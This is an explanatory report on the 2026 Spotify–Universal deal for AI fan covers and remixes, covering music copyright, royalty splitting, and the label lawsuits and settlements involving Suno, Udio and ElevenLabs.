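# The Spotify and Universal Music Group deal for AI-made fan covers and remixes

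## The rights and payments behind an AI cover or remix

On 21 May 2026, Spotify and Universal Music Group announced licences for a tool that will let fans use generative AI to make covers and remixes of songs by "participating artists and songwriters". Spotify will sell the tool as a paid add-on to its Premium subscription. As of early December 2026, the tool has not launched. Spotify plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

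Spotify has the audience (761 million users at the time of the announcement, 293 million of them subscribers), the subscription money and the software, but it owns almost none of the music on its service. Universal is the largest of the three major labels, ahead of Sony Music and Warner Music Group. It controls recordings through labels such as Republic and Interscope, and songs through a separate business, Universal Music Publishing Group. Spotify needed licences from both sides of Universal because a recorded track is two pieces of property, the recording and the song.

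### Two copyrights in every track

A recorded song has two copyrights, one protecting the melody and any words and the other protecting a particular recording of them. This section calls them the publishing right and the recording right. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* that different rules apply to the two works and that people commonly own and license them separately.

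Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released it in 1974, and Whitney Houston's version came out in 1992. The song has one publishing right, and each of the two recordings has its own recording right. Someone who wants to use Houston's recording has to deal with whoever controls that recording and whoever controls Parton's song.

Musicians often control the rights to neither the song nor the recording. Songwriters commonly assign their rights to a publisher, and a label usually ends up in charge of licensing a recording, whoever made it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office in *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*. A company can therefore have the legal power to license a song against its writer's wishes. This is why the word "participating" matters in the May announcement, in which Spotify and Universal promised to use only the work of artists and songwriters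 who agree, or "opt in".

A licence for Universal's recordings alone would have let Spotify alter the sounds but not use the underlying songs. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's global head of music, named both Universal Music Group and Universal Music Publishing Group as licensors when he presented the tool to investors, in remarks broadcast by the New York public radio station WNYC in *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* The licences also have to cover listeners other than the fan who makes a track, because all Spotify users will be able to play the results, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*.

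Spotify already had a direct licence from Universal's publishing arm, signed in January 2025. The two companies said it applied "across Spotify's current product portfolio" in the United States and several other countries (Fortune, 2025). That portfolio did not include a tool that rewrites songs, which is probably why the 2026 deal included new publishing terms.

Even with both licences, Universal cannot clear every track from its own labels. A hit may have five writers with four publishers. If Universal controls the recording but another company controls part of the song, Spotify also needs that company's permission.

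### An ordinary cover

Parton's song can also show how differently American law treats the things a fan might want to do with it. (The song is only an illustration. Neither company has named it as part of the tool.)

A wedding band that wants to record its own version of Parton's song and put it on Spotify does not normally need her permission. Section 115 of the US Copyright Act provides a compulsory mechanical licence. Once the owner of a song has allowed a recording of it to go on sale in the United States, anyone may make and distribute another if they follow the procedure and pay the royalty.

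The U.S. Copyright Office lists the licence's limits in *Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords*. The wedding band may rearrange the song to suit its style, but it may not alter "the basic melody or fundamental character of the work", and it cannot claim a copyright in its arrangement. The licence covers only audio, so a video needs separate permission. It also gives no right to use anyone else's recording. The band does not need permission from Houston's label because it does not use the label's recording.

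Songwriters lose control over who records their songs, and even a star cannot avoid this. The Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018) gives the example of Taylor Swift, who with her label at the time withdrew her music from Spotify in 2014. The withdrawal removed her recordings but could not stop other people from recording her songs.

The simplest AI cover, like a wedding band's, combines an old song with new sounds, so a company could try to argue that the compulsory licence covers it. That licence would be a poor basis for Spotify's product, though, because a user who asked for new words or a different tune would exceed it, and it does not cover remixes. Spotify and Universal chose to negotiate an opt-in licence instead. As a result, a songwriter who cannot keep a wedding band's version off Spotify can keep the same song out of the AI tool.

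### A remix

If a producer keeps Houston's vocal from her recording and puts a house beat under it, different rules apply because the producer is using her actual sounds. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, as reproduced by the online law library Justia, the owner of a recording has the exclusive right to make new works in which its sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". The recording also contains Parton's song, so the producer may need one licence from the owner of the recording and another from the owner of the song, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More*, its guide for musicians who build on existing music. No compulsory licence covers this use, so either owner can refuse or ask any price.

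The producer's only alternative is fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide it case by case, considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. The Copyright Office rejects the popular belief that using seven seconds or less is always safe.

A single track can require permission from several rights owners. The Office's example is "Old Town Road", for which the rapper Lil Nas X bought a beat online for $30. The beat's producer, YoungKio, had made it from a banjo and other instruments on a Nine Inch Nails recording, "34 Ghosts IV", so Lil Nas X needed licences from both YoungKio and Nine Inch Nails. A later remix with Billy Ray Cyrus built on the same material. Anyone who puts such a track into an AI remixer faces the same set of owners, and permission from the label that released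 it may not cover the others' rights.

Some AI methods clearly count as remixing. Source separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass, leaves the original sounds in the result. Voice conversion, which makes a sung recording sound like another singer while keeping the melody and words, is harder to classify. If a program turned Houston's vocal into a baritone, her label could argue that the program had altered the label's sounds "in quality", and the user could answer that every sound in the output was new. Spotify is paying partly for a licence that makes this argument unnecessary for songs in its tool.

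### An imitation of a voice

In the last case, a program generates a new performance in a voice like Houston's without taking any sound from her records. The recording right does not apply here, because the same section 114(b) excludes new recordings that consist entirely of independently made sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". Congress had human sound-alikes in mind, but the wording has no exception for machines. Whether a developer may copy recordings to train the program is a separate question. The publishing right still applies because the new recording uses Parton's song, but that right protects Parton, not Houston, whose voice is being imitated.

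Singers have to rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. The right comes from state law and varies by state. The U.S. Copyright Office's report on digital replicas, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), found that most states recognised it in some form, but Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina did not. Many states limited it to commercial uses, and Ohio exempted musical works. Houston died in 2012, so her estate would also need a state where the right continues after death. Twenty-seven states had such a rule at the time, with terms ranging from 20 years in Virginia to 100 in Indiana. In Tennessee, the right lasted as long as someone kept exploiting it.

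Courts also disagree about whether section 114(b), which permits sound-alikes, overrides these state laws. The leading case suggests that it does not. Bette Midler sued Ford over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Ford had a licence for the song, but in 1988 the federal appeals court for the western states let her claim go ahead, reasoning that "a voice is not copyrightable" and so copyright law had not displaced her rights in it. The court later ruled the same way for Tom Waits. A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in 2008, in a case the band The Romantics brought over an imitation of their sound in a video game. New York and Louisiana have copied the sound-alike exception into their own statutes, presumably to avoid the conflict, which narrows the protection they give. The Copyright Office agrees with the singers, arguing that a voice is a product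 of biology and training rather than a work of authorship. It asked Congress to state plainly that section 114(b) does not override voice rights, and recommended a new federal right against unauthorised digital replicas.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It extended the state's publicity law to voices, including simulated voices that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. Two provisions are relevant to a company in Spotify's position. A person can be liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, even if a customer makes the track. A label with an exclusive contract can also sue on its artist's behalf.

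Owning a singer's recordings does not by itself give a label ownership of the singer's voice. Whether Universal can license a particular voice depends on the artist's contract. Spotify therefore has a legal reason, apart from good relations, to want the artist's agreement as well as Universal's. The artist's consent is one of several that both companies would be dealing with in late 2026.

European law also gives authors moral rights, which they keep even after selling the copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can insist on credit and object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. The United States applies these rights very weakly to music, and British songwriters can waive them by contract. In France, authors cannot sell or waive them, and performers have a version of them too. A French songwriter might therefore be able to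 object to a degrading remix even if her publisher had licensed it. It is hard to predict how a French court would treat a songwriter who had opted in to fan remixes in general and then objected to one.

### What the fan would own

A fan can probably claim very little copyright in an AI cover or remix, at least in the United States. The Copyright Office addressed the question in January 2025, in the second part of its AI report. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), says that copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". Typing a prompt does not meet that standard. A passage quoted in *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn't Constitute Authorship* (2025), from the legal news site IPWatchdog, ties this conclusion to "current generally available technology",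 so the Office could reconsider if users gain finer control.

Revising a prompt many times does not make a user an author either. Some people had argued that the user gradually becomes one, but the Copyright Office replied that this amounts to claiming a copyright for hard work, according to the *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* by the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory. The Library of Congress's *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that about half of the more than 10,000 comments the Office received addressed copyrightability, and that the vast majority of these agreed that material generated wholly by AI is not copyrightable.

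In the Office's view, a fan who picks "I Will Always Love You" and asks for a bossa nova version has therefore authored nothing. A fan who sings a new harmony, or who creatively cuts up and rearranges the output, might own that contribution. The Office also accepts that protection can continue where a human-authored work remains perceptible in the output. In a fan remix of this song, though, the human work a listener can hear is mostly Parton's and Houston's, and their copyrights do not pass to the fan. Spotify's terms of use could further reduce the fan's share.

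### How the money divides

Fans may own nothing, but their tracks will still collect plays, and on Spotify plays are how music earns money. The company does not pay a fixed rate per play. It sets aside a share of its revenue, the royalty pool, and divides the pool among rights holders according to their share of listening:

payment = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

Suppose that the pool for recordings in one country is $1,000,000 for a month, that listeners there played 200 million tracks, and that 500,000 of those plays went to one small label. The label receives $1,000,000 × 500,000 ÷ 200,000,000, which is $2,500, or half a cent per play. If AI remixes add 50 million plays to the total but no money to the pool, the label's payment drops to $2,000, even though its music is played as often as before. This effect, called dilution, gives Spotify and Universal good reason to stress that the tool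 carries its own charge and that artists' income from it will come "on top of what they already earn".

Spotify calculates the publishing money separately. If the publishing pool in the example were $250,000, the same 500,000 plays would bring the owners of the songs $625. Recording money goes to the label or, for many independent musicians, to a distributor, which pays the performer according to their contract. Publishing money is divided further because American law treats a stream as both a public performance and a reproduction of the song. Societies such as ASCAP and BMI collect the performance money and typically pay songwriters and publishers directly. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit, has collected the reproduction money under the compulsory licence since 2021. Publishers can also negotiate their own terms outside the compulsory licence. Universal's publishing arm did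 so in 2025, and Spotify has announced similar American deals with Kobalt and BMG.

When the wedding band's cover is played, the band earns the recording share, Parton's side earns the publishing share, and Houston's label earns nothing. A licensed remix of Houston's record pays her label and Parton's side in the proportions they have negotiated. For an AI cover, Parton's side can still claim the publishing share, but there may be no singer or band to take the recording share. The fan probably has no copyright, and the artist whose voice or style the track imitates did not perform on it. Copyright law has no default split for that case, so the contracts have to set one. Spotify and Universal did not publish their contracts in May, and Spotify's plan for paying artists for these plays came later in the year.

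## 2023 to 2026: from unlicensed AI covers to licensed AI music services

On 4 April 2023, an anonymous TikTok user called Ghostwriter977 released a song named "Heart on My Sleeve" on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and several other services. Ghostwriter977 wrote and produced the song and used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, neither of whom took part. It spread after he posted a clip on TikTok on 15 April. Two days later Universal, whose label Republic Records releases both artists' music, sent takedown notices to the platforms. Before it came down, the song had about 600,000 plays on Spotify, 275,000 views on YouTube and 15 million on TikTok.

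Fans were already sharing AI covers of existing songs, such as a Rihanna version of Beyoncé's "Cuff It" and a Freddie Mercury version of Michael Jackson's "Thriller". "Heart on My Sleeve" was harder for Universal to challenge because it was a new song. Universal owned neither the song nor the recording, and American copyright law does not protect a voice.

Universal's best claim probably concerned the first few seconds of the track, a spoken tag that the producer Metro Boomin uses on his records. Ghostwriter977 had no permission to use it. YouTube requires a complainant to identify the part of a video that infringes, and The Verge found that Universal may have pointed to the tag. Universal reportedly could not use Content ID, YouTube's automatic system for matching uploads to known works, because it did not own the song, so it had to report new copies by hand. Without the tag, Universal would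 probably have had to rely on state publicity laws or the goodwill of the platforms.

The BBC estimated that the song earned at least $1,888 on Spotify, about a third of a cent per play, and Billboard estimated that it earned $9,400 across all services.

### How often people alter songs

AI voices were new in 2023, but fans had been speeding up, slowing down and remixing songs for years. The most detailed measurements come from Pex, a company that sells software for recognising music online. Pex matches the audio itself, so it can identify a recording after someone has changed its speed or pitch. A search by title would miss most of these tracks, because fewer than 1% of those Pex identified had a word such as "nightcore" (a sped-up style) or "slowed" in the title.

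A Pex survey from January 2023 to January 2024 covered hundreds of millions of tracks on more than 20 platforms. More than 38% of the music on TikTok was altered, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over 38% of music on TikTok is ‘modified’*. The share seems to depend on the sample, since Pex's *2023 TikTok data report* put it at nearly 31%. Across more than 20 platforms, the figure was 19%, according to Kill the DJ's *19% of Songs Have Modified Versions*.

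The 19% includes changes that few listeners would notice. Pex counted any track whose speed differed from the original by 1% or whose pitch differed by one cent (a hundredth of a semitone). Some uploaders may make tiny changes to escape automatic detection, and their tracks aren't evidence of what fans want to hear. Pex raised the pitch threshold to 25 cents for a later count of songs on the March 2024 Billboard chart, described in its *Modified audio spotlight*. Altered versions still made up 80% of the total for "One of the Girls" by the Weeknd, Jennie and Lily-Rose Depp.

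These surveys mostly count uploads to social platforms, where an altered song may earn its uploader nothing. On streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music, it earns royalties. Pex found over a million altered tracks on streaming services, or DSPs, according to its *More than 1M modified audio tracks are on DSPs*. An altered version of Lady Gaga's "Bloody Mary" had reached 25 million streams and one of Childish Gambino's "Heartbeat" 19 million, according to Mixmag's *Over one million manipulated tracks found on streaming platforms*. At a third of a cent per play, 25 million streams would be worth roughly $80,000. Pex believes that most such tracks are unlicensed and that the money often goes to whoever uploaded them.

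Pex sells its detection service to rights holders, so it gains from making the problem look large. Its figures also measure people's taste for alterations that anyone can make with free software, which does not show how many fans would pay for an AI tool.

Andrew Sanchez, the chief executive of the AI music company Udio, said in an interview that "90+ percent" of Udio's users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song (Music Business Worldwide, *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*, 2026). He gave no data and was promoting a product built around such requests. But his claim is more direct evidence, because people who already use an AI music generator are at least closer to Spotify's likely customers than people who speed up songs on TikTok.

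Labels have joined in too. The researchers Sánchez-Olmos and Viñuela describe how sped-up songs moved from online subcultures to TikTok, where their popularity led the industry to release official sped-up versions.

### The lawsuits of June 2024

Udio and its larger rival, Suno, generate whole songs, including vocals, from a typed description. Suno launched its web app in December 2023, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Udio followed in April 2024 with a team of former Google DeepMind researchers and $10 million from investors. It could finish a song in under 40 seconds, and users were soon making about 864,000 songs a day.

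On 24 June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies for copyright infringement. The labels asked for up to $150,000 per work in the Udio case, according to the website AI Musicpreneur. They mainly targeted the copies that the companies had made to train their models, because the recording right does not cover imitations.

In its 2024 answer, Suno acknowledged that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels' own. The labels quote that answer in a later complaint, which PayAuthors summarises in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Udio made a similar admission. Both companies say the copying was fair use.

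Part of their defence depends on how the models work. Sanchez says that a model analyses a large amount of labelled music and learns the general patterns of jazz, for example, or of a four-chord sequence. He says people wrongly imagine "sampling machines on a huge scale" that stitch together pieces of different records. If he is right, the output normally contains none of the labels' sounds, and the companies can argue that they used the recordings for a new purpose. The labels reply that the purpose matters less than the damage. Under their theory of market dilution, machine-made songs can harm the market for human recordings through sheer numbers, even if no song copies another.

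The labels' second argument concerns how the companies obtained the audio. Suno and Udio both admit taking recordings from YouTube with the program YT-DLP. Suno repeated its admission in an October 2026 filing, covered in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Udio made its admission in April, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio’s ‘confidential’ data* (2026) reports. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that hinders direct downloads. The labels argue that bypassing it violates section 1201(a) of the copyright statute, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a work.

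Udio answered that the cipher controls copying, not access. The statute does not forbid an individual act of bypassing a copy control. On 15 April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed Sony's claim to proceed, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). He put off classifying the cipher until the court had more facts. Bypassing an access control is a separate violation from infringement, so both companies could win on fair use and still lose on this claim.

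### Three settlements

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and then made a deal with Suno. The three agreements differ most in what users may do with the songs they make.

| | Universal and Udio | Warner and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Licence for a new Udio platform | Licence for the same platform | Licence for new models; Suno retires its old ones |
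| Artists' consent | Artists opt in | Artists opt in | Participating artists; no public list when the models launched |
| Downloads | None | Similar restrictions | Users can still download songs |
| Payment | Amounts not public | Amounts not public | A share of Suno's revenue; the label decides how to divide it among artists |

Udio gave its users 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had already made and then switched downloads off, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026). Suno kept downloads, but its agreement with Warner required it to retire all its earlier models, as Constantin reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). Retiring the models stops Suno from earning money from them in future but does not undo the original copying, so Universal and Sony could continue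 their suit.

Sanchez described a Udio user asking for a favourite song "covered by this other artist from a totally different time period or genre", or writing new lyrics for a song in an artist's style. Udio would allow either only if the artist had opted in, and would add limits to keep the artist comfortable. Two days later, Spotify announced a similar plan with Universal.

It is less clear what artists consent to at Suno. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that the company's new models generate music inspired by the licensed work of "participating artists". In *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*, the newsletter writer zinstrel reports that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, promised to pay the music company BMG for model training and, separately, for "new experiences" with opted-in artists. That wording suggests that a label can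 license recordings for training while its artists decide only about features that use their names or voices. An artist who declined those features might still have recordings in the training data.

The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal in June 2026 over where the AI settlement money goes, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

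### Walled gardens and open studios

Universal calls a service with no downloads a "walled garden". Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, defended the idea on a Billboard podcast in January 2026. He said fans should be able to interact deeply with an artist's music inside the service, but should not post the results on social media, Spotify or Apple Music. Otherwise they would "effectively use artists' content and their brand to create derivatives" that compete with the artist elsewhere. Asked whether this was why Universal had not settled with Suno, Nash cited the litigation and then more or less said yes.

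Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, who had spent nearly two decades at Warner, replied on 2 February in a LinkedIn post titled "Open Studios, not walled gardens". He argued that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, there would be no streaming, no licensed platforms for user-made videos, and no hits from bedroom producers.

Nash is right that an exported remix would dilute the royalty pool for everyone else, including the artist it imitates. Pex's figures show that altered songs can collect tens of millions of plays, but nobody has measured how many of those replace plays of the original. Someone who hears a sped-up song on TikTok may look for the original, and labels would be unlikely to release official sped-up versions if they thought the format only cost them money.

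The labels are still collecting evidence. Houghton (2026) reported in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* that in October 2026 Universal and Sony asked a court to make DistroKid, which delivers musicians' tracks to streaming services, reveal how many AI songs pass through it. This data would help establish how much AI music reaches the market, but the labels would also need listening figures to show that it displaces human recordings.

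Universal's agreement with Spotify further complicates Nash's argument. Covers and remixes made with Spotify's tool will be in the same app as the originals, so they will compete with the artist there too. Universal can reasonably defend this because the artist will have agreed and will be paid. But that defence means Universal's real objection is to derivatives it cannot control or charge for, and that it apparently accepts competition from derivatives on the right terms.

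Sinclair's history is selective. YouTube and TikTok did grow because people could upload almost anything, and the industry eventually found ways to profit from them. But Spotify, the best-known example of what Sinclair calls "streaming as we know it," grew as a closed system whose subscribers cannot take a song out of the app and post it elsewhere.

A harder problem for open studios is how to pay the right people once a song leaves the service. Content ID recognises existing works, so it does little to catch imitations, as "Heart on My Sleeve" showed. Suno watermarks the output of its new models, but the watermark can show only that a song came from Suno, not whose music influenced it. Some companies hope to build "attribution engines" that would trace, say, 10% of a song to one singer and 3% to another. Sanchez doubts this can work, because a model does not assemble its output from identifiable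 pieces. He compares it to asking a person who hums a new tune which childhood songs produced it. Suno's deals avoid the problem by paying labels a share of its own revenue. But when a Suno song later earns royalties on Spotify, the artists whose recordings trained the model receive nothing extra under those deals.

Sinclair's argument is stronger for people who write their own songs. A teenager who writes lyrics and uses Suno for the backing music will want to release the result, and a generator is of little use to her if she can't. Nash's complaint about using an artist's "brand" does not apply to a song that imitates nobody. The two executives are partly defending different products. A remix of a famous record keeps most of its appeal even if it stays in the app where the fan made it, while a new song usually needs an audience elsewhere.

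Services that try to keep AI-made songs on their own platforms also can't fully contain them, because anyone can record what comes out of a speaker. Nor do people need these services to imitate voices, as Ghostwriter977 did with software available before Udio existed. After Warner's deal with Suno, Reddit users predicted that a Chinese model would soon "fill the gap" left by restricted services. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, suggested that a similar worry about unregulated foreign competitors may explain why Warner let Suno stay open.

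Sanchez calls Udio's restrictions a best effort. He thinks that a federal right of publicity would make it easier to remove unauthorised imitations, and that some songs might leave the platform "two years, five years down the line" if everyone involved is comfortable. In the meantime, Udio has bought copy protection from BuyDRM to protect its songs from the kind of copying that it admits to having done on YouTube. BuyDRM uses the Google, Apple and Microsoft systems that control playback on most devices, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

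Spotify entered this dispute in February 2026, when it said it had the technology for AI covers and remixes but needed the rights. It wanted fans to make and play these tracks on Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI ‘derivatives’ as new revenue stream for artists* (2026) noted that this put the company somewhere between the two camps.

### Suno at the end of 2026

Suno released its licensed models on 9 September 2026. Paying subscribers get the main model, v6, and an experimental version called v6-wild. A faster version, v6-mini, is open to everyone. Users can edit one section of a finished song, replace a line of the lyrics or combine several sources into a mashup, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Suno has licences from Warner, BMG and Believe, a French company that distributes independent musicians' work and owns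 the distributor TuneCore. Shulman says the new models contain no data from Universal or Sony.

Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). No court has decided whether they are right. This matters to Suno because the value of starting again with licensed models depends on keeping them free of unlicensed material.

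The allegation came with a second lawsuit on 18 September, which greatly increased the damages Suno could face. The original Suno case covers 560 recordings, which the labels chose as examples because Suno would not reveal what it had trained on. Once they gained access to the training data, they tried to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August but suggested a separate suit, and they filed one over 60,202 recordings. At $150,000 each, the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, the original 560 recordings could cost Suno $84 million and the 60,202 could cost it about $9 billion. Courts rarely award the maximum for every work, but that upper limit is more than three times the $2.45 billion at which investors had valued Suno by early 2026.

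Suno has again pleaded fair use, along with copyright misuse, a defence against owners who try to extend their control beyond what copyright law allows. On 30 October it asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). It argues that the first ruling may settle whether training was fair use, whether market dilution counts as harm and whether the YouTube cipher is an access control.

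The court keeps postponing that ruling. By March 2026, the date for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, had been moved to 8 January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). Saylor has now given the parties until 22 June 2027 just to file their motions. Spotify's planned launch would therefore come before the court decides whether Suno needed a licence for its training. If Suno wins, companies will have less reason to pay for training data, but they will still need licences to remix a recording or cover a song.

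GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs. Nobody disputed that Suno had ripped the songs from online streams and used them for training, according to the law firm CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). A Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026). The Danish society Koda has also sued Suno.

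American publishers and musicians have also brought claims against Suno. The publisher Reservoir sued in October, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have proposed a class action that accuses Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Suno now faces claims over recordings, songs and musicians' identities, and a settlement with Universal and Sony would resolve only some of them.

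None of this has pushed Suno towards becoming a service for fan remixes. The venture firm Sequoia Capital promotes it as a place where people create instead of just listening, and says in *Suno's Mikey Shulman* that 90% of daily users make something.

### Udio and ElevenLabs

Udio has gone further in reaching agreements with rights holders. After Universal and Warner, it signed licences with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, the publisher Kobalt, and Believe. It promised to launch its new closed platform in 2026, reportedly under the name Starstruck. In May, Sanchez said the existing service offered perhaps 5% of what was possible.

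Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal. In June 2026, Judge Hellerstein refused to let it add 30,442 works to the 333 already in its copyright suit against Udio (MLex, *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio*, 2026). He thought adding so many works near the end of document discovery would cause more disputes and a lot of extra work. Sony filed a second suit against Udio in July (Moon, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, 2026).

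In the latest order in the original case, on 1 December, Judge Jeannette Vargas gave Udio until 18 December to hand over a sample of its logs, which record what users typed and the songs they received. The two sides have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs could be used to test Sanchez's claim that over 90% of users want something in the style of a favourite artist or song. If the claim is right, that would be good for companies selling licensed remixes, but it could also help Sony argue that Udio attracted customers by offering substitutes for its artists. The court has postponed all conferences in the case without setting new dates.

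On 10 September 2026 Universal announced a licensing agreement with another competitor, ElevenLabs, which is best known for AI speech. It was ElevenLabs' first agreement with a major label. ElevenLabs is developing a platform on which fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of tracks by participating artists. The platform will also offer "personalized vocal experiences" (ElevenLabs, 2026). Universal's artists may now receive similar requests for consent from Udio, ElevenLabs and Spotify.

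## February 2025 to April 2026: Spotify builds the tool and seeks the rights

Spotify was working on remix tools well before the labels settled with Udio and Suno. Reports of software that would let Spotify users remix and mash up songs go back to April 2024, according to Complete Music Update's *Spotify super premium will offer better audio, remixing tools and pre-sale tickets* (2025). By early 2026, the company was telling investors that it had the technology but not the rights.

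### From "Music Pro" to the October pledge

The licence that Spotify signed with Universal in January 2025 covered its existing service, but both companies wanted it to lead to new things to sell. Fortune reported that Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, called it an example of "Streaming 2.0", his plan to earn more through subscription tiers and extra products instead of relying on listener growth. In their joint press release, which Music Business Worldwide (2025) published in full, the companies promised to speed up "product innovation".

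Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Spotify was considering a tier called "Music Pro". It would cost up to $5.99 a month on top of an existing subscription, and would offer better audio, access to concert tickets and tools for mixing songs by different artists. AI would power some of these features. An individual American subscription cost $11.99 a month at the time, so Music Pro could have raised the bill by up to half. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and a Spotify spokesman declined to confirm the details, according to a Reuters summary on TechCentral.

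The sources also said that Spotify still lacked some of the rights it needed from the major labels. Complete Music Update guessed that the missing label was Sony, since Universal and Warner had just signed new deals. It also pointed out that a remix tool would need separate permission from every company that licenses music to Spotify. Better audio needs no such permission, which may be one reason the remix tool has taken much longer.

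On 16 October 2025, Spotify announced that it would develop "artist-first" AI products with all three major labels, Merlin and Believe. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop ‘artist-first’ AI music products* lists the company's four promises. Spotify would launch products by reaching agreements first, "not by asking for forgiveness later". Artists and rights holders would choose whether and how to take part, and they would be paid and credited. The tools would not replace human artistry. Rob Stringer, chairman of Sony Music Group, saw the announcement as an acknowledgement that licensing in advance was "the only appropriate way" to build such products.

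The pledge offered a choice to "artists and rightsholders", who are often different people, but Spotify did not explain what would happen if a label wanted to take part and its singer did not. The pledge seems to have given Spotify few of the rights it needed, because its executives were still asking for them four months later. But Spotify was by then spending money on the project. It had started to build a research laboratory and a product team for generative AI, and planned to combine its own work with that of other technology companies.

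### Two earnings calls

On 10 February 2026, Gustav Söderström, the co-chief executive in charge of technology and product, told investors that AI music fell into two categories: new songs that artists make with AI tools, and derivatives of existing music. He expected the new songs to come from many AI platforms but to find their audience on Spotify, and he argued that a growing catalogue had always been good for the company. On derivatives, he said that existing works are extremely valuable in film and television, but that musicians had no real way to earn money from their back catalogues through AI. He blamed "the absence of a rights framework", according to Spotify's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026).

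Söderström said that "everything we see" showed listeners wanted to interact with their favourite music. His figures were for Spotify's mixing tools, which let people control the transitions between songs in a playlist. Listeners had mixed 50 million playlists and were making more than a million transitions a day. This is fairly weak evidence of demand for AI covers, since a transition leaves both songs largely unchanged and listeners were not paying extra to make one.

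His fellow co-chief executive, Alex Norström, claimed on the same call that "no rightsholder is against our vision". That could be true even though the licences were missing, because a label can like the idea of AI remixes and still reject the price. Some labels were interested. Days earlier, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, had told analysts that the "superfan tiers of the future" would all include AI tools for making music, and that Warner was already discussing them with streaming services, as Music Business Worldwide reported.

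Nobody on the call asked which royalty pool would pay for plays of derivatives. Complete Music Update (2026) considered this the important economic question. If derivatives share the ordinary pool and cost Spotify less than other music, the company could keep more of the money when people listen to them. If they have a separately funded pool, each play of an original song could earn more as listening moves to derivatives. The writer doubted that Spotify would volunteer for the arrangement that was best for musicians.

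Söderström described the obstacles more fully on the next call, on 28 April. He said existing artists were missing out on AI because copyright was much more complicated for derivatives and "the attribution problem of who should get paid what is much harder", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Co-CEOs outline AI ambitions and more on Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). The analyst Doug Anmuth had also asked whether derivatives would affect Spotify's costs or profit margins. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Söderström did not answer that part of the question, and he gave no figure when another analyst asked how Spotify might price an AI music tier.

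He did explain how Spotify hoped to earn more from its keenest users. The free tier reaches people who listen occasionally and Premium suits the average listener, but until Spotify began selling extra audiobook hours, it could not charge the heaviest users more. He called such purchases "top-ups". The AI tool that Spotify announced three weeks later follows the same model, as a paid add-on to Premium.

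### A folk song becomes a dance track

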